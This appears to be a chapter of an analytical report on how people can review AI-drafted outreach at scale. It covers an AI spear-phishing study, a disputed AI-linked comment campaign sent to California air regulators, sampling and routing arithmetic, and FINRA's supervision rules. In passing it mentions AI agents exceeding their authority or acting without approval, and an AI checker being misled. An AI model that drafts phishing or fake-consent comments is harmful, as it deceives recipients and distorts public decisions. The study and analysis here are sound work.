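A careful reviewer can make a harmful message work better. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with phishing emails, which try to trick people into doing something that helps a criminal, such as clicking a dangerous link. The links in the study were harmless. The 101 participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups and recorded who clicked.

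| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email, for comparison | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI | 54% |
| AI, with human review | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 54% and 56% is too small to distinguish from chance. Strangers who hadn't signed up for marketing emails would probably have clicked less often.

The reviewers improved the text of 48% of the drafts they handled, usually by changing a word or two. Even when a draft needed no changes, they spent about a minute checking it. They also corrected the background information in 8% of cases, for example when the software had researched the wrong person.

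The reviewers knew the subject, took their time and could change whatever they liked, so the review was substantive by any procedural test. But they judged each draft by whether the recipient would believe it, so every correction served the deception. Heiding and colleagues point out that a very good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so an outsider could not have spotted the problem by reading the finished email.

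The click rates are out of date, because the study used models from 2024. Only a year earlier, several studies had found that AI needed human help to match experts, whereas in this one it matched them alone. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites a more recent large-scale study of personalised phishing, from the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Today's models are surely no worse at phishing. The experiment's finding about reviewers doesn't depend on the model, since a dishonest sender will always have reviewers check for what the sender wants.

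Most senders of outreach are honest, but their interests still differ from the recipient's. Suppose an AI system drafts a sales email to a bakery with four employees and adds that the free version would probably be enough for them. A salesperson with a quota deletes that sentence. The email is still accurate and polite, and the log records a considered change by a person, but the bakery may pay for something it doesn't need.

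Senders and recipients often both want a fault removed. A wrong company name or an invented compliment embarrasses the sender and annoys the recipient, so a reviewer has every reason to remove it. Review is weaker when the fault benefits the sender, as an exaggerated deadline or a missing price can. It is weakest when the email should not be sent at all, because the sender has already decided to send it.

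This limits how far the evidence from clinics applies to outreach. In Biro's experiment, the faults could harm the patient, and the doctors presumably wanted to catch them, though they mostly failed. A salesperson may notice an exaggeration and leave it in. Seeded faults won't reveal this unless some of them benefit the company, and a tester who works for the same sales manager is more likely to plant a wrong name than a profitable half-truth.

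### The 20,000 comments in Southern California

Many messages together can also do harm that no single message does. The clearest dispute about this concerns comments sent to the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, board members had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules.

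An agenda item usually gets fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced a flood of comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant with ties to the gas industry, had hired the company.

That headline goes beyond the evidence. The article says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied that the company used any AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. CiviClick also denies sending emails without people's consent.

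It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. Klink said they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he was promoting his own campaign in a sponsored article. He also pointed to opposition from almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge bans or penalties on gas appliances in court, which may have worried the board more than the emails did. Still, agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision.

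The agency also questioned who had written the comments. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five answered. Two said they had sent the comment, and three knew nothing about it.

The figure of three out of five can't be applied to the other 20,000. The 167 people who didn't answer may have been indifferent supporters of the campaign, or they may have taken the agency's question for spam. The agency drew no conclusion about the whole batch. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

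In the San Francisco Bay Area, at least ten people also found that a campaign using another platform, Speak4, had sent emails to air regulators in their names without their consent. When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to constituents who seemed to have written through CiviClick about a gas pipeline, they learned that those people hadn't sent the messages.

Submitting a comment in someone's name without their agreement is a serious but ordinary fault, and a reviewer could catch it by checking for a record of consent before the comment goes out. A campaign in which everyone did agree is a harder case.

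### When every message is acceptable

Suppose a town has 9,000 adults, and the council proposes a bus lane that 6,000 of them favour and 3,000 oppose. One person in 1,000 on each side writes in without prompting, so the council gets six comments for the lane and three against.

A company that owns car parks then hires a firm that knows who the opponents are. The firm's AI system emails all 3,000 and offers each a draft comment based on their street and how they travel. One in ten accepts, and these 300 people read their drafts, change what they disagree with and send them. The council now has 303 comments against the bus lane and six in favour.

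Each comment is sincere, accurate and approved by a real resident, and the emails inviting the comments were accurate too. Yet the comments run 50 to one against the lane in a town that favours it by two to one. Neither the residents nor an employee who checked each draft would have seen anything wrong, because the distortion came from the choice of whom to contact.

Campaigns sent officials mass mailings long before AI, using postcards and form letters. Officials could recognise a form letter because hundreds of people had sent the same words, and they could treat all the copies as the work of one organisation. With AI, each letter can mention a different street and a different reason. This personalisation improves each comment but makes the letters harder to interpret as a group, because 300 letters from one campaign can look as if 300 people each wrote their own.

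Elected officials pay attention to the number of comments they get, and Klink explained his own success by saying that the agency's staff weren't used to getting tens of thousands of emails. One can argue that the council is at fault if it counts comments as votes, since their purpose is to supply facts and arguments, and a careful council would notice that the 300 comments contained perhaps five arguments. But the number of comments can still influence a council that is less careful.

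Volume can also make careful reading impossible. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people getting 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting, according to a CalMatters transcript. At another hearing, reported by KALW (2026), he asked how anyone could find "three or four real human beings" among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours. If each comment were 150 words long, reading all 30,000 once would take about 315 hours, or two working days for 20 people. A city that size may not have 20 people to spare, so the few comments residents wrote themselves could easily go unread.

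A private inbox can fill up the same way without any campaign. Suppose 200 companies each send a software founder one well-researched agent email a week. At 30 seconds per email, considering them all takes an hour and 40 minutes a week. Each company has sent one relevant message, and its reviewer can't see the other 199. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, but as Kgomo observes, a recipient can't tell from a single tailored message how many others the sender has written.

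AI-generated outreach also harms other senders. The novelist Robin Sloan argues that AI-written promotion raises the "noise floor", making it harder for people to send sincere emails about their work. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, a Sierra Club adviser similarly says that all public comments lose credibility as AI writes more of them. Even a reviewer who cared a great deal about the recipient would overlook these harms, because they fall on people who never received the message.

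### Who might go unheard without it

The strongest reply is that many of these messages come from, or reach, people the old system left out. Writing to a regulator takes time, confidence and good English. In a document on federal rules, the White House (2024) gave the example of a newcomer who uses AI to help draft a comment, but it also warned that mass computer-generated comments could strain agencies. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted by Planning Magazine, says online commenting already brings in people with caring responsibilities, shift work or disabilities. An AI draft may make commenting possible for some of them.

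The same is true of outreach that offers a service. A health system might use AI to write to 20,000 patients who are overdue for a cancer screening, in each patient's own language. The air regulator received as many messages, but these go to 20,000 different inboxes, and each takes half a minute to read. Some patients will live longer because of the message. Limiting the programme to what one nurse could write by hand would prevent very little harm.

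Even in the bus lane example, the council is misled because only one side could pay for a campaign, not because of the volume of comments. Suppose a cyclists' group emails the 6,000 supporters with the same offer, and one in ten accepts. The council then has 606 comments in favour and 303 against, which exactly matches the split of opinion in the town. It has about three times as many comments to read, but a much better idea of what residents want.

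This defence works best when a group speaks for people who would otherwise be silent. Such a group may not exist, or may have no money. In Southern California, the people who stood to breathe cleaner air were presumably harder to organise than companies that sell gas. The defence also does little for the staff who have to read everything, and it doesn't cover cold emails like the ones Jay received, because their senders weren't at risk of going unheard.

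California has tried to set a rule based on who is commenting. Its legislature passed SB 1159 with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the bill became law on 30 September 2026. AI systems now don't count as a "person" under the state's public records and open meetings acts, as GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) explains. Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, wanted to let agencies disregard comments from machines.

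Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, two civil liberties groups, objected that the bill would create barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. A California Assembly committee analysis proposed amendments to protect people's right to use AI for their own comments and to make it unlawful to pretend that a person had taken part.

That distinction is sensible, and it would help against comments from people who don't exist or never agreed to write. It wouldn't help against the car park company's campaign, because all 300 commenters are real residents who used AI to say what they think. To see that their comments give a false picture of opinion in the town, the council would need to know whom the company had contacted, which it couldn't learn from the letters.

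## What can support or replace reading every message?

A company that sends 10,000 AI-drafted emails a day would need about 100 people to check them all, and those people might still catch only a third of the faults. Most senders will use something cheaper, and some cheaper methods catch problems that a person reading one draft at a time would miss.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a share p of the drafts contains a fault. A randomly chosen draft is sound with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. That gives:

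chance of seeing at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of drafts are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one faulty draft 63% of the time, and a sample of 299 will contain one 95% of the time. So if a company checks 299 randomly chosen drafts and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that its fault rate is below 1%. Checking them takes about 18 hours at 3 minutes 38 seconds each, or one day for three people.

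The result assumes that the reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only a third, finding no faults in 299 emails is consistent with a fault rate of up to 3%, and they would have to check almost 900 to support the original claim. A company that has measured its reviewers' catch rate with seeded faults can make this correction.

| Emails checked, no fault found | Fault rate is below, if reviewers catch everything | Fault rate is below, if they catch a third | Hours of checking |
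|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 15% | 4 |
| 299 | 1% | 3% | 18 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 181 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1,812 |

Sampling finds repeated faults without much reading. Suppose somebody leaves an old price in the product description, and the AI system quotes it in 5% of the emails. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and correcting the description fixes all 500. If the company finds and corrects the error before releasing the batch, no customer sees the wrong price.

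Sampling does almost nothing to protect the recipient of a rare fault. If one letter in 10,000 asks a widow to pass on the charity's thanks to her late husband, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it. A sample of practical size also cannot show that a dangerous fault is very rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one reply in 10,000 omits an urgent warning, a clinic would have to check about 30,000 replies, more messages than many clinics send in a year, and find no such omission.

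Samples are also easy to misuse. The first 299 drafts of the morning may all go to dentists, so they show little about the emails to builders. A clean sample from last month doesn't cover a new model or new instructions. If 1% of drafts are faulty, a company that samples 299 every day will get a clean sample about one day in 20, and a manager could show a client only that sample.

### Letting software choose what people read

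With routing, software checks every draft and sends the doubtful ones to a person. If the software flags 80% of the faulty drafts and the reviewer catches 70% of those, together they stop 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the faulty drafts. The other 44% are sent, including the 20% that the software didn't flag and no person read.

Whether this is better than reading everything depends on how much more carefully people read the shorter queue. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 drafts are faulty, and the software also flags 5% of the sound ones. People then have 650 drafts to read.

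| Arrangement | Reviewers needed | Faulty drafts stopped | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, catch a third | 101 | 67 | 133 |
| Read flagged drafts, catch 70% | 7 | 112 | 88 |
| Read flagged drafts, catch a third | 7 | 53 | 147 |

Routing stops more faults than full review here only if reviewers catch at least 42% of the faults in flagged drafts. They may well do so, because about one flagged draft in four is faulty, compared with one in 50 overall, and rare faults are easier to miss. But faults were nearly as common in Biro's experiment, and the doctors still missed most of them, so a company would have to measure how much better its reviewers do on flagged drafts. Even if they do no better, the routing in the third row lets through only 14 more faulty emails a day than full review and needs 94 fewer people, which is a good trade for sales emails.

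Many routing systems give each draft a confidence score, such as a 95% chance of being sound. The scores are calibrated if they match the actual error rates, so about 50 of every 1,000 drafts scored at 95% should be faulty. A company can test this by having people check a few hundred drafts at each score level. If the rate at 95% is 150 faulty drafts per 1,000, the scores are too high.

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 2% of drafts are faulty, software that scores every draft 98% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone choose which drafts to read. Scores can also be right on average but badly wrong for one group, such as customers who write in Portuguese. Somebody also has to choose the score below which a person reads the draft. When the queue gets too long, the easiest way to shorten it is to lower that cut-off, and the records will still show that a person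 reviewed every flagged draft.

The harder problem is that automatic checks can miss the same faults. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 20% still get through and the second check adds nothing. A model that checks its own drafts, or those of a closely related model, may miss a false claim for the same reasons that it wrote it. A different company's model may catch such claims, but not errors in the records that both models use. If the donor database wrongly lists a widow's husband as alive, both models will treat him as alive. To catch that error, the second check needs another source, such as a register of deaths.

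Recent evidence on using AI to check AI-generated text is mixed. In the 2025 study of patient-portal drafts, the AI checker found more errors in the drafts that clinicians discarded. This suggests it detected something they also disliked, although clinicians can discard error-free drafts too. But Lijo's AI reviewer could be misled about the quality of the drafts, and a company could accidentally mislead its own checking model in the same way by telling it that the drafts are excellent.

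Academic publishing is a larger and less controlled test. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, so some reviewers had apparently delegated their reviewing to AI. About one in 20 papers accepted by two other leading conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. A program that looked up each reference would have found most of these without judging the papers.

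Ordinary software can compare a quoted price with the price list, test whether a link works, and block messages to anyone who has asked not to hear from the company. These checks aren't affected by fatigue and don't rely on a language model's judgment of what sounds plausible, but they can't determine whether a compliment is deserved.

Naito objects to using AI to verify AI, because somebody must verify the verifier, and a person who approves its results is certifying text that nobody has reviewed. The objection is strong where one error can be fatal, but it is too strict for sales email, because a company can test a checker without reading everything it passes. In the example above, 40 faulty drafts remain among 9,350 unflagged ones. A random sample of 299 unflagged drafts would contain at least one faulty draft about 72% of the time, so a week of daily samples would give a fair idea of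 what the software misses. But even a well-tested AI checker doesn't count as human review under the EU's rules for published text.

### Approving claims and recipients first

People can also do their reviewing before the AI writes anything. They approve the list of recipients, the claims a message may include and the passages that must appear word for word, and the AI varies only the rest. A software company might approve 40 claims about its product, each with a source and an expiry date. Approving them at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, whether the company sends 100 emails or 100,000.

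The person who approves a claim has time to look for evidence and ask a colleague. The person who approves the recipients can ask whether they would want the message at all, which reviewers rarely consider when working through drafts. For example, a charity could remove the recently bereaved from its list before the AI drafts any letters.

FINRA, which regulates American brokers and requires them to file certain advertisements, makes a similar distinction between what may vary and what may not. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* exempts new versions of a template the firm has already filed if the only changes are updated statistics and certain kinds of factual narrative, such as a description of recent market events that makes no predictions. A firm can therefore update a fund's latest return every quarter without a new filing, but it can't add a new reason to buy the fund.

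Language models make it harder to keep messages within approved claims. If the approved claim is that a product "can reduce" energy bills, the AI may write that it "will". Software can prevent this by inserting approved claims word for word and rejecting any draft that alters them. It's less clear how to handle statements that are misleading only in combination. "This fund pays a monthly income" and "congratulations on your retirement" may both be true, but together they suggest that the fund suits this retiree, which nobody has checked.

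Someone still has to review the text the AI writes freely. Suppose the AI may write one sentence of 20 words about the recipient, and a reviewer needs five seconds to read it and 30 to check it. Reviewing 10,000 emails then takes 97 hours, or 17 people. That is far fewer than 101, but a company that wants to avoid this review has to limit the sentence to facts that software can verify, or leave it out. Much of the safety comes from giving up some of the personalization the language model was meant to provide, so the email will look more like a mail merge.

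### Sending more slowly, sending less and asking first

In staged sending, a company sends 100 emails, waits, sends another 1,000 and only then sends the rest. A fault that affects 5% of emails will almost certainly appear in the first 100, but the company may not hear about it. If one in 50 recipients of a faulty email complains, there is less than a 10% chance of even one complaint from the first 100, and the company would have to send about 3,000 to be 95% sure of getting one. Staff should therefore read the first batch instead of waiting for complaints. Staged sending also exposes early recipients to faults in order to protect later ones, which is hard to justify if a fault could cause serious harm.

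A delay between approval and sending gives people a chance to change their minds. A salesperson who notices an invented statistic in one email can stop the others that contain it. Holding emails overnight also lets the sender catch news, such as layoffs at the recipient's company, if a person or program checks for it in the morning. Urgent messages, such as a reply to a patient with chest pain, can't wait overnight.

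A cap on volume is the simplest way to keep review possible. The company limits its drafts to what its reviewers can properly check, so if five reviewers can check about 500 emails a day, it drafts no more than 500. A cap also limits the damage from one bad day. Sales teams will like this arrangement least, since every unsent email looks to them like a lost customer, and they can get around the cap by opening more accounts. Caps also don't limit the total number of emails a person receives, because 200 companies can each stay within their caps and still fill the same inbox.

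Asking recipients first means the sender doesn't have to guess what they want. If AI Village's agents had written only to people who had opted in, Rob Pike would not have received his thank-you note. But the chair caner who liked his note wouldn't have received it either, and patients can't request an invitation to a screening programme they have never heard of. Opting in also doesn't make a message accurate. It should cover only what the person agreed to, so signing up for a monthly newsletter shouldn't count as asking for a personal email about every page they view.

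Making refusal easy means less work for the sender but more for recipients, who get at least one message before they can say no. It works only if one refusal applies to every list and every AI agent the company uses. Guido van Rossum's reply, "Stop", should be enough, even though he didn't click an unsubscribe link.

### Limiting the flow without judging it

Naito proposes a more elaborate limit for institutions that receive more AI-assisted material than they can review. It would control how much reaches reviewers without assessing quality, because an AI assessor would introduce its own errors and human assessors would use up the time the limit is meant to save.

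Each submitter proves their identity and gets an allowance for each period. Software then scores each submission using features it can count. For a patent application, these might be the number of claims, the number of pages and the number of references. It divides each count by the median for past applications to get a ratio x, and calculates:

score = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

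The weights w reflect how much each feature adds to the review time. An application at or below the median on every feature scores 1. If all the weights are 1, an application at twice the median on all three features scores 8. With those weights, one with ten times the median number of claims scores 10 however short it is, because a low value on one feature doesn't offset a high value on another.

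Submissions within the allowance and below a set score go straight to the reviewers' queue. All others must first go through a slower route. Naito sets four requirements for this route: it must not involve judging content, it must not use reviewers' time, it must require a verified person's time instead of money, and it must require that time separately for each submission. A fee would not work because one high enough to deter a large company would shut out everyone else. Naito's example of a route that meets all four requirements is a waiting period that a verified person has to sit through for each extra submission.

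Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, say 100 a week, and whatever they don't finish waits, so they never have to skim to keep up. The queue can still get long, and if submissions keep growing at a compound rate, the institution can admit only a shrinking share of them. Naito presents the design as a way to gain time. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed values, it postpones overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening supervision. In most runs, this advantage disappears if the design's effect on the workload fades within about six years.

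Simpler limits already exist, and some have failed. In 2026 arXiv, a public archive of scientific papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. When the European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

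Naito does not propose the design for a company's own outreach, where it would make little sense. A sales team controls its own volume, so an ordinary cap is enough, and a company that imposed a waiting room on itself could also bypass it.

The design fits the receiving end better. An email provider could let each verified sender write to, for example, 20 strangers a day, then require a wait before each additional one. The score would add almost nothing, since cold emails are short and simple and the problem is their number. Naito accepts that the design can work without the score, as a limit on submissions combined with the cap on review hours. Even without the score, it would specifically hurt senders who rely on writing freely to thousands of strangers. A fraudster would have to find thousands of real people willing to wait.

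It would also hurt the health system that writes to 20,000 patients about cancer screening, because a rule that ignores content treats an invitation the same as a sales pitch. Exempting senders who already have a relationship with the recipient would solve most of this problem, and a provider can check for earlier correspondence without judging the new message. The rule wouldn't restrict the bus lane campaign, because 300 real residents each sent one comment and would all be within their allowance.

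Advance approval saves reviewers time because one decision clears thousands of messages, but this also conflicts with the requirement that each submission take separate effort. Advance approval keeps the claims accurate but doesn't limit how many people receive them. Anyone who relies on it for unsolicited mail therefore also needs a cap on the number of messages sent.

### How American brokers combine these methods

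Brokers have had to supervise large volumes of messages for decades, and their rules combine several of these arrangements. Under FINRA's current rule, a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", and a principal (a licensed supervisor) generally has to approve it before use. Exceptions include messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which firms may review according to risk, without reading all of it before it goes out.

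Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, a firm that doesn't check all correspondence in advance must train its staff, document the training and follow up to make sure they obey the procedures. The record of a review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action on significant problems. The rule also states that "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review"; California's law on messages to patients is less specific about what counts as review. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own activities, or have their pay or job depend on the people they supervise. By that standard, a salesperson is a poor choice to approve emails sent in their own name and counted towards their own quota.

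Suppose a broker's AI system writes a different email to each of 1,000 clients about the same fund. If each email is a separate communication, it has one recipient and counts as correspondence, so a principal may not have to approve it in advance. If the emails are one communication in 1,000 wordings, a principal has to approve it before use and might have to read all 1,000 versions to know what it contains.

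According to FINRA's published answer about chatbots, the class of the messages depends on the nature and number of the recipients, which leaves open whether 1,000 emails that make the same case for the same fund count as one communication. Another FINRA answer supports treating them as one. A script for a sales seminar is a retail communication if the firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors in 30 days, even at separate events, and the emails share something like a script. But the clients never see the AI's instructions, whereas seminar audiences hear the script itself.

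If each email counts as correspondence, a firm could send 1,000 different letters that nobody has read under risk-based review. Yet a principal would have to approve an identical letter to 26 people, even though one reading covers every copy. The 1,000 letters would still have to be fair, balanced and not misleading, and the firm would remain responsible for them. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the list of clients, the claims about the fund and the required warnings, and then check a sample of the finished emails before release.

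In July 2026 FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed making the distinction much less important. Firms would decide for themselves which retail communications need a principal's approval before use, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications, and whether the message appears tailored to an individual. FINRA gave the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason. It accepted comments until 11 September, and the 25-person threshold stands unless a change takes effect.

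The notice also contains unusually good data on how well approval works. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use. A principal has to approve each communication before the firm files it, yet FINRA found about 17,000 (10%) noncompliant. These were not personal emails, and a missing disclosure can make an advertisement noncompliant without making it false. The data also don't show how many problems the principals had already fixed. Still, if licensed supervisors who answer to a regulator approve this many noncompliant communications, a sales manager's approval can't guarantee much.

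The rate was far higher among new firms, which have to file some material at least ten business days before using it. FINRA found 69% of their 1,295 first-year filings noncompliant. A firm's age is easy to look up, and here it predicted faults very well. A sender could likewise read every draft from a new campaign, employee or model, then move to samples once the results are good.

When communications are checked only after use, misleading ones can circulate until the review is finished. Firms can file many communications with FINRA up to ten business days after first use, and in 2025 its staff took another 15 business days on average to review them. An investor could therefore rely on a misleading advertisement for about five weeks before the firm received FINRA's letter.

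Some commenters on the proposal thought the old rule no longer worked. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) argued in its *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that approval before use suited firms that produced "a countable number of discrete pieces". Gupta, in a comment with the same title, wanted the debate to focus on whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that writes the messages. Collins, in another comment with that title, supported the change but asked how firms should carry out and document reviews after use. Collins is right to worry about this, because a firm that no longer has to approve each message could spend the time on better controls or just save the money. When FINRA earlier proposed risk-based review of transactions and correspondence, two commenters objected that it would weaken supervision.

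FINRA has been less definite about AI agents. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists risks such as agents acting without human approval, exceeding their authority, and taking so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. For generative AI in general, it mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. Firms can follow all of these suggestions without reading each message before it is sent. At the time, brokers most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents, not to write to clients.

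The next edition followed on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The suggested safeguards for agents include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or account changes. Even without access to payments, an agent that can send email can still persuade a client to move money.

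### Matching the arrangement to the message

Whether reviewing a sample is enough depends on how severe a fault could be. A company can accept a known fault rate if the worst outcome is embarrassment, but a clinic can't accept one for missed emergencies. Checks after sending help little if a mistake can't be reversed. A second email can correct a wrong appointment time, but it can't undo a vote that has taken place. When the recipient hasn't consented to contact, the most important decision is whether to write to them at all, so somebody should make it before any draft exists.

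The table applies this to the kinds of messages discussed so far. The pairings are judgements, since hardly anyone has compared these arrangements on real outreach.

| Message | Worst likely harm | Can the sender put it right? | Did the recipient agree? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Missed visit | Usually | Yes, as a patient | Approved template, software checks of date and name, small sample |
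| Reply to a patient's symptoms | Death | Often not | Yes, the patient asked | A clinician reads every reply after noting the urgency, with an AI checker as an extra |
| Screening invitation | Patient left out or wrongly reassured | Partly, if someone notices | Existing patient, but did not ask | Approved list and text, a check of who is missing, staged sending, easy refusal |
| Answer to a contact form | Wrong price or promise | Usually | Yes | Routing, plus a sample of the drafts that the software passes |
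| Broker's recommendation to a client | Loss of savings | Often not | Client, but may not have asked | Approved claims and warnings, and an independent reviewer for each recommendation |
| Appeal to a past donor | Distress, such as a letter to the dead | Partly | Gave before | List checked against deaths, fixed passages, sample before release |
| Rejection of a job candidate | Lost job | Only if someone notices soon | Applied, or the recruiter made contact | A person examines the ranking, then a delay before sending |
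| Comment to officials in a resident's name | Distorted public decision | Not after the vote | Must agree to the exact text | The resident approves it, and the campaign discloses whom it contacted |
| Cold sales email | Wasted time, false claims | Rarely worth a second email | No | Approved recipients and claims, a low cap, one-step refusal |
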